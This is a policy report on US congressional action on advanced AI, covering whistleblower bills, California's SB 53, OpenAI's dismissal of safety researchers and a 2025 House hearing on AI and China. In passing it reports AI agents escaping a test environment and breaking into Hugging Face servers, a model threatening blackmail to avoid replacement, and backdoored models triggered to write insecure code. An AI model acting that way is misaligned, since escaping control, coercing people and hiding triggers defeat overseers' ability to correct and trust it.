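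Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. They want a ban on imposing such agreements, similar to the SEC's ban. Gitau and colleagues would add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue and possible prison sentences for individuals who retaliate.

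The bill's broad definition of AI would cover thousands of companies that will never build anything dangerous, but most of them would have little to fear, because the bill protects only confidential reports to the authorities and to the companies' own managers. An employer might still object that the definition is too broad and that "could potentially" is too low a threshold for a security lapse.

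### The sponsors and the bill's progress

Grassley's original co-sponsors were Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz. Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley had questioned the witnesses at the September 2024 hearing, but not about whistleblowers. Blumenthal did ask about them, but he is not among the seven sponsors that BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, listed in 2026. The seventh sponsor, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, was not yet a senator at the time of the hearing. California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the House version.

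The two lead sponsors justified the bill by pointing to AI companies' contracts. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Coons's office wrote that severance and non-disclosure agreements had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to approach the government. Grassley had been writing whistleblower laws for decades, and the background note in his announcement cites a letter he sent to Altman in 2024, more than six weeks before Toner and Saunders testified. The hearing may have helped win over some of the co-sponsors, but Grassley plainly didn't need persuading. People can also believe that employees should be able to report a stolen model without expecting AGI soon.

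The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, probably because it concerns employment. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, whose subcommittee had heard the insiders, but that committee could not advance the bill. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office publicised a letter from 22 organisations to the HELP Committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. BillTrack50's 2026 entry still listed the May 2025 referral as the last action.

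In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation act. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the defence act over the war with Iran, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In recent years Congress has usually finished the act in December, so the amendment may not be decided until the end of 2026. A broader draft law on AI also contains whistleblower provisions.

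### California's law

California acted before Congress with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law sets safety rules for developers of the most advanced models and protects some of their employees as whistleblowers. A reported danger must be much more serious to qualify under SB 53 than under Grassley's bill.

| | Grassley's bill | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
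| Who can report | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What danger counts | "Substantial and specific" danger to safety, health or national security | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Who can receive the report | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers |
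| Contracts | Cannot waive the whistleblower's rights | Developer may not make or enforce one that prevents a protected report |

A model that might help someone kill 20 people could meet the test in Grassley's bill but not the one in California's SB 53. SB 53 might also not protect an engineer outside the safety team who noticed weak security. But it is stronger on contracts, because it forbids the gagging clause itself, whether or not a whistleblower has defied it. It also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, which is part of what the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

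Grassley's bill covers only breaches of federal law. Gitau and colleagues point out that someone who reported a breach of California's AI rules might get no federal protection unless the breach also involved a substantial danger.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A few months earlier, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI gave two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

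OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. After the researchers published a letter about their dismissals, the company said it had conducted "a thorough investigation" before firing them (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

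The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure advanced AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Neither side has published enough about what the three shared for outsiders to tell who is right.

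Even on the researchers' own account, Grassley's bill might not have helped them. As employees, they would have been protected if they had reported a danger or a security lapse to Congress or a regulator, but METR and Redwood are private organisations. Korbak might argue that METR was a permitted recipient because it was working for OpenAI with authority to investigate, but a court could easily disagree. He would also need to show that he had reported a danger and OpenAI's failure to deal with it, rather than merely answered an investigator's questions. OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information.

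California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. That view is reasonable, because a company would otherwise have to trust every employee to choose a responsible recipient for its secrets. But outside groups may understand a technical warning better than any regulator, which was part of Saunders's complaint in 2024. Gitau and colleagues propose a compromise close to the Right to Warn letter's fourth principle. They would protect someone who went public after official channels had failed, or when the danger was serious and imminent, unless the information was classified.

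Two other OpenAI employees would have had a much easier case if the company had punished them. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, they warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from House Democrats that cites the New York Times. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Grassley's bill would probably have protected the two employees, because it describes a similar situation, in which managers refuse to act on a warning about a specific danger.

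Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had called the October dismissals "outrageous", and on 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent that letter to Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked the company to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place, and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. If that promise covered disclosures to outside safety groups, it would go further than Grassley's bill, but employees would again have to rely on the company to keep it.

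## The House China committee hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark told the House China committee that powerful AI might be 18 months away. Clark had run policy at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and he was speaking for Anthropic, so he did not need the protection of a whistleblower law. The committee studies competition with China, so its members had more reason than most to care about a near date. Members heard the forecast several times in 100 minutes, but none of them asked Clark what evidence he had for it.

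Sixteen members attended and fourteen asked questions. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the committee, opened by announcing "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. He discussed smuggled chips and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised American developers that January, but not AGI. Two other witnesses testified alongside Clark. Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Thomas Mahnken, a specialist in military innovation, led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence research institute.

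### Clark's dates

Clark gave his forecast in his opening statement and returned to it in answers to four members. The transcript from the House Select Committee on China shows that his wording varied considerably that morning. He repeated the forecast in written answers he sent in September.

| Occasion | What he said | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening statement | Powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Possible in about 18 to 21 months |
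| Answer to Darin LaHood | Anthropic expects "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026 | Expected in 18 months |
| Answer to Seth Moulton | Very powerful systems will get built in "single-digit years" | Any time up to 2034 |
| Answer to Jill Tokuda | A conversation about the effects on society will be needed in "3 or 4 years or so" | 2028 or 2029 |
| Answer to Ro Khanna | "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" | A flat statement, 18 to 21 months |
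| Written answers, September 2025 | Very powerful systems expected in the "2026-2027 window" | Any time up to December 2027 |

Someone who thought powerful AI was more likely than not by early 2027, and almost certain within nine years, could honestly say all of these things. But Clark never explained his view that way, and the different timelines call for different plans. A legislator with 18 months has to rely mostly on existing agencies and laws, while one with nine years could set up a new agency and negotiate a treaty. Clark began his "single-digit years" answer to Moulton with "As I said", but a few minutes earlier he had told LaHood 18 months.

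Tokuda asked Clark whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they rely on and the disruption they cause. Clark said that if Anthropic was right about powerful systems, people would need to rethink the resulting changes in society, and should be ready for that conversation in three or four years. He was probably talking about the technology's social effects, which he may have expected to come later than the technology itself. Even so, he was suggesting that a discussion of those effects could wait until 2028 or 2029. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI policy blogger thezvi complained that Clark talked about jobs as if his own chief executive had not predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be automated within five years.

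Clark also changed his term for what he was predicting, from "powerful AI" to "extremely powerful systems" to "truly transformative technology". He offered no test for any of them, which makes it harder to say now whether the date was met. The date was not a disclosure, because Anthropic had already given the White House nearly the same window in its March 2025 proposals for the government's AI plan.

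The best evidence for Clark's forecast was in an addendum to his written statement, where he used it to show that DeepSeek was behind. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another language model. DeepSeek's original R1 managed a median speedup of 0.4%, and the version released in May 2025 managed 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6, from October 2024, reached 26.25%, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reached 200%. An experienced human engineer reached 400%. In seven months Anthropic's models had gone from about a fifteenth of the human result to half of it.

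That trend matters for timelines because AI that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. But the task is narrow and a computer can measure the result, so a model could excel at it and still be poor at choosing which research is worth doing. A member could have asked Clark whether he had assumed the trend would continue when he gave his date.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

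Clark was the only witness whose employer sold AI. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, was the only member who asked about conflicts of interest, and her concern was political. She noted that senior people at Anthropic had come from the Biden administration and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Clark replied that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

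Anthropic's commercial interest was easier to see. Clark's first request was for tighter controls on chip sales to China, and he also said that for two and a half years every leading AI company had underestimated how many chips it would need. A company short of chips benefits when Chinese customers can't buy them, and also if the lack of chips holds back Chinese competitors. Faster government purchasing would have helped Anthropic more directly, since all 18 US intelligence agencies already had its Claude Gov models. A forecast of an early date therefore suited the company, though that does not show it was insincere.

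He wanted Congress to invest in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, so that it could test models for dangers to national security. Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to such tests in August 2024 and kept "full autonomy" over whether and when to release its models, so expanding them would have placed little burden on the company. Khanna, a California Democrat, raised a requirement that might be more of a burden, suggesting that for some high-risk uses an outside body should have to verify at least that a company was meeting its own standards.

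Clark said it was too early. Government and industry should first agree on good tests, ideally within a year, and Congress could then consider whether voluntary testing was enough. That order is defensible, because a law that fixes the wrong test may be hard to change. But Khanna's minimum didn't require an agreed test, since the companies had already written their own standards. thezvi thought Clark should have said yes. If the tests were ready in June 2026 and powerful AI arrived at the end of that year, as Clark's own dates suggest, Congress would have only about six months to debate, pass and start enforcing a law.

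Clark was also inconsistent about whether safety slows progress. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether it would slow the country down, Clark compared safety to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars, and said Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off. He later told Khanna that the question of mandatory checks showed the challenge of weighing safety against moving ahead "as quickly as possible".

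Some of his testimony did go against his company's interest. He volunteered that Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model, had attempted blackmail in an experiment. The model was acting as an assistant at a fictional company, and emails implied that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial, and that models from every major developer did similar things. (He added that America could manage such risks at home but not in China, which turned the admission into another reason to win.)

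### Beall's two races and Mahnken's doubts

Beall argued that the United States was in two races with China. The first was the familiar contest for economic and military advantage, now with AI as a tool. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". Whoever built it might lose control of it, so building it first would not necessarily mean winning.

He gave no date for AGI, saying nobody knew when it might arrive, but he described a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might come before anyone was ready. Like Toner in 2024, he was reporting opinion in the industry. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of people losing control of AI and of people using it as a weapon. If uncontrollable systems looked imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about limits on superintelligence and ways to verify them.

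The distinction is useful because speed helps in the commercial race, but a country that reaches superintelligence sooner has less time to learn how to control it. However, both races depend on the same chips, data centres and researchers, so the "deregulation and acceleration" Beall wanted in order to win the commercial race would probably bring superintelligence closer as well.

He gave LaHood a partial answer to this problem, saying that relative speed is what matters against a rival. If safeguards delay American developers by three months and chip controls delay Chinese developers by the same amount, the American lead is unchanged. This works only if the controls are effective, and Beall himself cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced chips into China the year before.

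Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, wrote that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop or when people would adopt it. This was the nearest the committee came to hearing a case against Clark's forecast, though Mahnken spoke before Clark and wasn't responding to him. He thought America could fail by scaring itself into slowing down until China overtook it, or by carelessly letting China keep taking its data and inventions. When Johnson asked whether too much attention to safety could reduce speed, Mahnken said "Absolutely" and that he worried more about not going fast enough. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

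Uncertainty doesn't favour speed as clearly as Mahnken suggested. If nobody can predict AI's course, nobody can rule out Clark's date, a loss of control, or decades of slow progress. To show that caution was the bigger danger, Mahnken needed a reason to think a Chinese lead was more likely or worse than an accident. His suspicion of China was a weak reason, since some eminent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, had already signed warnings about losing control of AI.

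Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican with a background in counterintelligence, said that China had tested a system that could generate 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, and asked whether the United States was prepared for an AI-accelerated cyberattack. Mahnken didn't answer the question. He said that the Chinese military treats war as a science with correct answers, and that its leaders might wrongly believe AI had found the answer for Taiwan and start a war they could not win. A false forecast of what AI can do might therefore be dangerous in itself. Nunn agreed, and said that Americans also needed to be realistic about what to expect from AI.

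### What the members took from it

The table groups the fourteen questioners by their main argument. "Speed" includes keeping China behind, for example with chip controls. Some placements are judgement calls, since nearly everyone said America had to lead and few denied that safety mattered.

| Member | Subjects raised | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khanna (Democrat, California) | Mandatory outside checks, jobs for graduates | Safeguards |
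| Tokuda (Democrat, Hawaii) | Cuts to federal agencies, companies' responsibilities, loss of control | Safeguards |
| Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, Illinois) | AGI safety, Chinese models, chip sales, misbehaviour in tests | Both |
| Neal Dunn (Republican, Florida) | Deceptive models, mistakes Congress might make | Both |
| Moulton (Democrat, Massachusetts) | Federal guardrails, an international agreement | Both |
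| Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | Electricity, AI that does AI research | Both |
| Moolenaar (Republican, Michigan) | Chip exports, Cold War lessons, skilled immigrants | Speed |
| LaHood (Republican, Illinois) | A proposed ban on state AI laws | Speed |
| Johnson (Republican, South Dakota) | Data centres abroad, whether safety slows progress | Speed |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat, New York) | The race to superintelligence, energy, chip controls | Speed |
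| Hinson (Republican, Iowa) | Copying and espionage, Anthropic's staff | Speed |
| Nunn (Republican, Iowa) | Chinese military AI, cyberattacks | Speed |
| André Carson (Democrat, Indiana) | Propaganda | Neither |
| Shontel Brown (Democrat, Ohio) | Training for workers | Neither |

Torres made the strongest case for speed. He wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, an idea that a congressional commission on China had already proposed. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Clark replied that the comparison was imperfect because private companies had built today's AI, but that the energy and computing power should be in America. Torres's argument depends on the assumption that a country will control the superintelligence it builds. Beall had questioned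 that assumption in his opening statement, but Torres put all his questions to Clark.

Torres also worried about electricity. He said China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added a little over 50. Clark estimated that the American AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027, roughly what the whole country had added in 2024.

Johnson said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", and that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Transformer's newsletter that week, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, quoted this as a sign that legislators were taking AGI seriously. But Johnson's next remarks were about losing to China. Beall had said in his opening statement that there might be a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence. Johnson recalled him as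 saying there might be a crisis if America lost the race, concluded "We have got to win", and asked about the risks of putting data centres abroad.

Nunn, too, was worried about the commercial and military race. He said that Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, intended to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before the West could establish its own. According to Transformer, the global affairs team at OpenAI, which competes with Zhipu, had just published an article making the same accusation in almost the same words. The most likely explanation is that Nunn or an aide had read it.

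Dunn had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter, and asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it, whereas nobody would know if Chinese models behaved the same way. This did not explain why Dunn was safe. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said yes. Anthropic's research had shown that a model can seem harmless until it meets a trigger word that makes it, for example, write insecure code. One of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for this. Dunn said he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better".

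In his written statement, Clark concluded from the same research that, because some risks are hard to test for, there is "a need for trust in AI model developers". It would be equally natural to conclude that outsiders should be able to inspect how a developer trained its model, since tests of the finished model can miss these risks.

Moulton, a former Marine officer on the Armed Services Committee, called for "a Geneva convention-like agreement" to limit what adversaries might do with AI. Two years earlier he had already warned in the Boston Globe that if America fell behind in military AI, someone else would set the moral limits. Mahnken told him that agreement on such norms was very far off. Beall thought the United States should decide what it wanted on autonomous weapons, superintelligence, and AI that upsets the strategic balance, for instance by inventing new missiles.

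Moulton thought America had to win the race before regulating, because it is hard to regulate from behind. That order is difficult to follow in the 18 months Clark had just given LaHood, since diplomats spent about three years negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Moran came closest to explaining why a near date might matter. He noted that programmers do not write a modern AI system's rules one by one, and said that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. He asked how America could use this ability and keep it from China. Clark wanted the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could already do AI research. He added that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail.

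Moran also asked which red line China must not cross. Beall said the danger starts when an AGI-level system can build its successors. That would be as dangerous in an American laboratory as in a Chinese one, and Beall proposed that the US government test for it. Moran agreed that the line was critical and ended by saying, "We have to win this race."

Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether that would endanger everyone whatever America did. She also asked whether a failure in any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. If so, beating China would not be enough. She had used her five minutes on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she had to request written replies. Clark's published answers cover questions from Moulton and from Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, but not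 Tokuda's.

### Was it the most "AGI-serious" hearing yet?

The forecaster Peter Wildeford called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", in remarks quoted by thezvi. A Transformer writer thought members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months before, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking.

A simple count does not support the claim. Four of the fourteen questioners, Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Torres and Tokuda, mentioned AGI or superintelligence. That is 29%, the same share as at the Senate hearing of September 2024, where Blumenthal and Blackburn were two of seven. Including Moran, who asked about automated research without using either term, raises the House figure to 36%. Most of the discussion was about beating China, as thezvi noted, and Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* presented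 the hearing as a debate about balancing safety and speed.

The content of the questions supports Wildeford's claim better. Members of both parties asked about AI that builds its successors, models that hide what they will do, and governments that lose control of their own systems. In 2024, only Blackburn's question about AI agents was comparable. However, the Senate had asked more pointed questions about timelines. Blumenthal asked directly when human-level AI would arrive, and Saunders gave him a probability. In the House, Khanna asked Clark when tests should be ready, but no one asked how likely Clark's date was. Wildeford's claim also applies only to public hearings, because the closed Senate forum of December 2023 was entirely about extreme risk.

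In September 2025, the economist Samuel Hammond told the House Oversight Committee that trends suggested the inventor Ray Kurzweil was "dead on" in predicting human-level AI by 2029 (Defense One, 2025). A year later, a congressional hearing considered the need for a binding and verifiable agreement with China on catastrophic AI risks, which is close to what Moulton had wanted. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) called that hearing the first of its kind.

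One member, Carson, remembered the June 2025 hearing mainly for its message about China. In a 2026 opening statement, Carson said the hearing had made clear that the stakes of the AI competition "could not be higher", and described a future of censorship and surveillance if Chinese models won.

### What happened to the bills and the written questions

On the day of the hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, with LaHood and Torres, introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi justified it by showing DeepSeek's privacy policy, which says the company stores users' information in China. An agency could avoid that problem by running a downloaded copy on its own computers. Clark's answer to Dunn is a stronger argument for the bill, because a hidden trigger would remain in the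 copy. Neither argument depends on AGI being near. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* lists the House bill as still in committee, and the site shows the Senate version at the same stage.

Beall had also recommended the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips after sale, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop China from using restricted chips through cloud services. The House left both out of the defence bill it passed in September 2025, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The bill did include an amendment from Nunn requiring the Pentagon to analyse the tools available against hostile AI.

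By the time Clark filed his written answers, on 10 September, the government had decided to license sales to China of the H20, a chip made by Nvidia. In June, Torres had asked whether the original controls had a fatal flaw, because they limited a chip's computing power but let China buy chips with very fast memory. Clark had replied only that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff. In his written answers, he said that the H20's memory was crucial for running advanced models, and cited an estimate that it ran them 20% better than the H100, which was still under export controls. He warned that selling the H20 on a large scale would help China just when Anthropic expected powerful AI to emerge. This was his most specific use of the forecast, and it supported a policy that Anthropic already wanted.

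Moulton had asked for non-negotiable international norms on military AI. Clark proposed keeping a person involved in high-risk decisions. To establish such norms, he recommended stronger export controls, faster adoption of AI by American security agencies, and a law to make CAISI permanent. He said the controls would give America bargaining power, but he didn't take up the idea of a Geneva-style agreement.

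Stevens had written that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" dangerous requests about biological weapons. Clark did not correct her, but he gave figures that contradict her claim. On 24 expert-level questions that specialists considered concerning, two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, or about half, while DeepSeek's updated model refused four.

CAISI still lacks the permanent footing he asked for. ArcaMax reported that a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would write it into law. By August, no federal AI framework had cleared committee in either chamber, according to The Center Square. That same month, Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary about CAISI's lack of permanent leadership, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

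Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act made less progress than any of these. He had introduced the subject with a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, in which people fight "a rogue AI army". He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. His bill would require AGI to be "aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. Like Altman's licensing proposal, it did not depend on a date for AGI. But nobody knows how to verify that a system has human values, or whose values to choose. Krishnamoorthi also said that companies should not release AI until they know it is safe. Such a rule would apply too late to prevent the danger that Moran and Beall discussed, because a company could use an unreleased system to build the next one.

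A post on the forum LessWrong, *YOU get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress!*, said that the bill could eliminate the risk of unaligned AGI from American laboratories. A commenter replied that even if the bill worked better than any law in history, it would eliminate only a very small fraction of the risk.

There is no sign that Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill. Khanna replaced him as the committee's senior Democrat in January 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). Krishnamoorthi lost the Democratic primary for a Senate seat in March, as AP's *Illinois Lt. Gov. Juliana Stratton wins Democratic primary for U.S. Senate* (2026) reports, so he will leave Congress in January 2027.

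In June 2026 Moran introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by his office, cites systems that accelerate their own development as one reason for the bill, the subject he had raised with Clark and Beall. In July he and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office said it would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident.

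Beall backed the July bill, and his answer about the red line may have influenced Moran. But Moran already understood automated research well enough to ask about it in June 2025. By the following summer there were also newer reasons to act. Rep. Lieu's office says he cited the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

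## Staff, fellowships and advocacy groups behind the hearings

Legislators who never questioned a forecast at a hearing could hear about it from an aide afterward, or might already have heard it in a private briefing. Few of these conversations left a public record, and most accounts of them come from people who were trying to persuade Congress and had some reason to believe they were succeeding.

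### What staff do with testimony

Aides find witnesses, draft questions, read the written statements, brief their member and follow up after the hearing. If the member wants a bill, aides work out what it should do, often with outside help, and Congress's lawyers write the legal text.

Akash and hath explain in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that the chief of staff usually has the most influence in an office, followed by the legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and finally interns and fellows. But an office may rely heavily on a fellow it trusts as its expert on a subject.

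Congress has about 12,000 aides, with an average age of 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Few of them know much about AI. Samuel Hammond, who had cited Kurzweil's 2029 forecast to a House committee, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that some aides tell him their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

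Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, after the office had produced some 750 reports in 23 years. The Government Accountability Office now has a team of more than 100 for similar work, which one expert on Congress called "better than nothing". An aide who wanted to check Saunders's three-year timeline therefore had few independent specialists to turn to. Company briefings fill much of the gap in Congress's knowledge, according to Transformer, which reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million.

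### How staff reacted to warnings about advanced AI

The most detailed account comes from Akash, who had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had just organised the public statement on extinction risk. Most of the staff had no firm view and were keen to learn, and some were already worried, though he had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. He met roughly four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation.

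This evidence is anecdotal, and little in it is about timelines. Akash usually mentioned superintelligence and loss of control only as part of a longer list of dangers. He also knew that aides are polite to visitors. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* thought many aides got their jobs through "skill at pretending that they're listening".

Even the aides who seemed genuinely concerned mostly had no plans to do anything. They told Akash they were glad somebody else was working on the problem. That is believable, since they have, as he put it, a hundred other priorities. So an office could accept a frightening forecast without changing what it did that week.

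Later evidence is thinner. Akash came to think there was more interest in hearing about AI that automates AI research. Two days after the House China committee's hearing, Abby Babby (2025), in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, told fellow advocates that policymakers already knew AI was "a big deal" and now needed to hear what to do about it. The post relied mainly on members' public statements, so it provides little evidence about their staff. A volunteer who lobbied congressional offices in 2026 found the meetings encouraging but hard to evaluate, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

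Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI extensively if a new select committee could do that work.

### Briefings outside the hearing room

Several advocacy groups have published counts of their meetings. ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. In a report posted in March 2026, it said it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices. The Center for AI Policy, which was drafting a model bill, had met more than 50 staffers, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. De Simone, a lobbyist for PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more advanced AI, reported speaking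 to 16 offices and planned to reach over 50 more.

These figures can't be added together, because some count people and others count offices, and the same few technology aides probably met with several of the groups. They also measure the groups' effort, since a briefing counts whether or not it convinced anyone.

Private meetings between congressional offices and former employees of AI companies are the hardest to trace, and there seems to be no published count of them. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic had briefed government officials, and Krishnamoorthi had met Clark before the 2025 hearing, but Amodei and Clark were still executives at the time.

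In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited senators to a private briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Hinton had quit Google so he could warn about AI (Common Dreams, *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*, 2026).

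In 2023 at least one former OpenAI employee worked in Congress, as an AI fellow in Blumenthal's office immediately after leaving the company.

### Fellows in congressional offices

That fellow came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places specialists in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. Horizon can pay their salaries because a 1970 law allows nonprofits to fund people who work in government. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which carries Horizon's call for 2027 fellows, mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni.

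Only some of the fellows worked in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. TechCongress, an older programme, says it has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, with no particular focus on AGI.

Fifteen fellows is few for a legislature with 535 voting members, but some worked in offices that were very important to AI policy. In 2023 Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who ran the Senate's AI forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal also had a fellow, so Horizon had fellows in offices behind both the Senate's AI roadmap and its best-known licensing proposal.

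### Did philanthropic money set the agenda?

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often prioritize preventing human extinction.

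Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared this focus would distract legislators from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that Congress might pay attention to AI only once. He wanted to know what the claims about catastrophe were based on and how likely they were to come true.

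Other critics objected to the conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's officials sat on Anthropic's board.

Bordelon also found that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, had sent out a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. Alstott asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND, which had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring, said the money had not influenced its recommendations and that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished.

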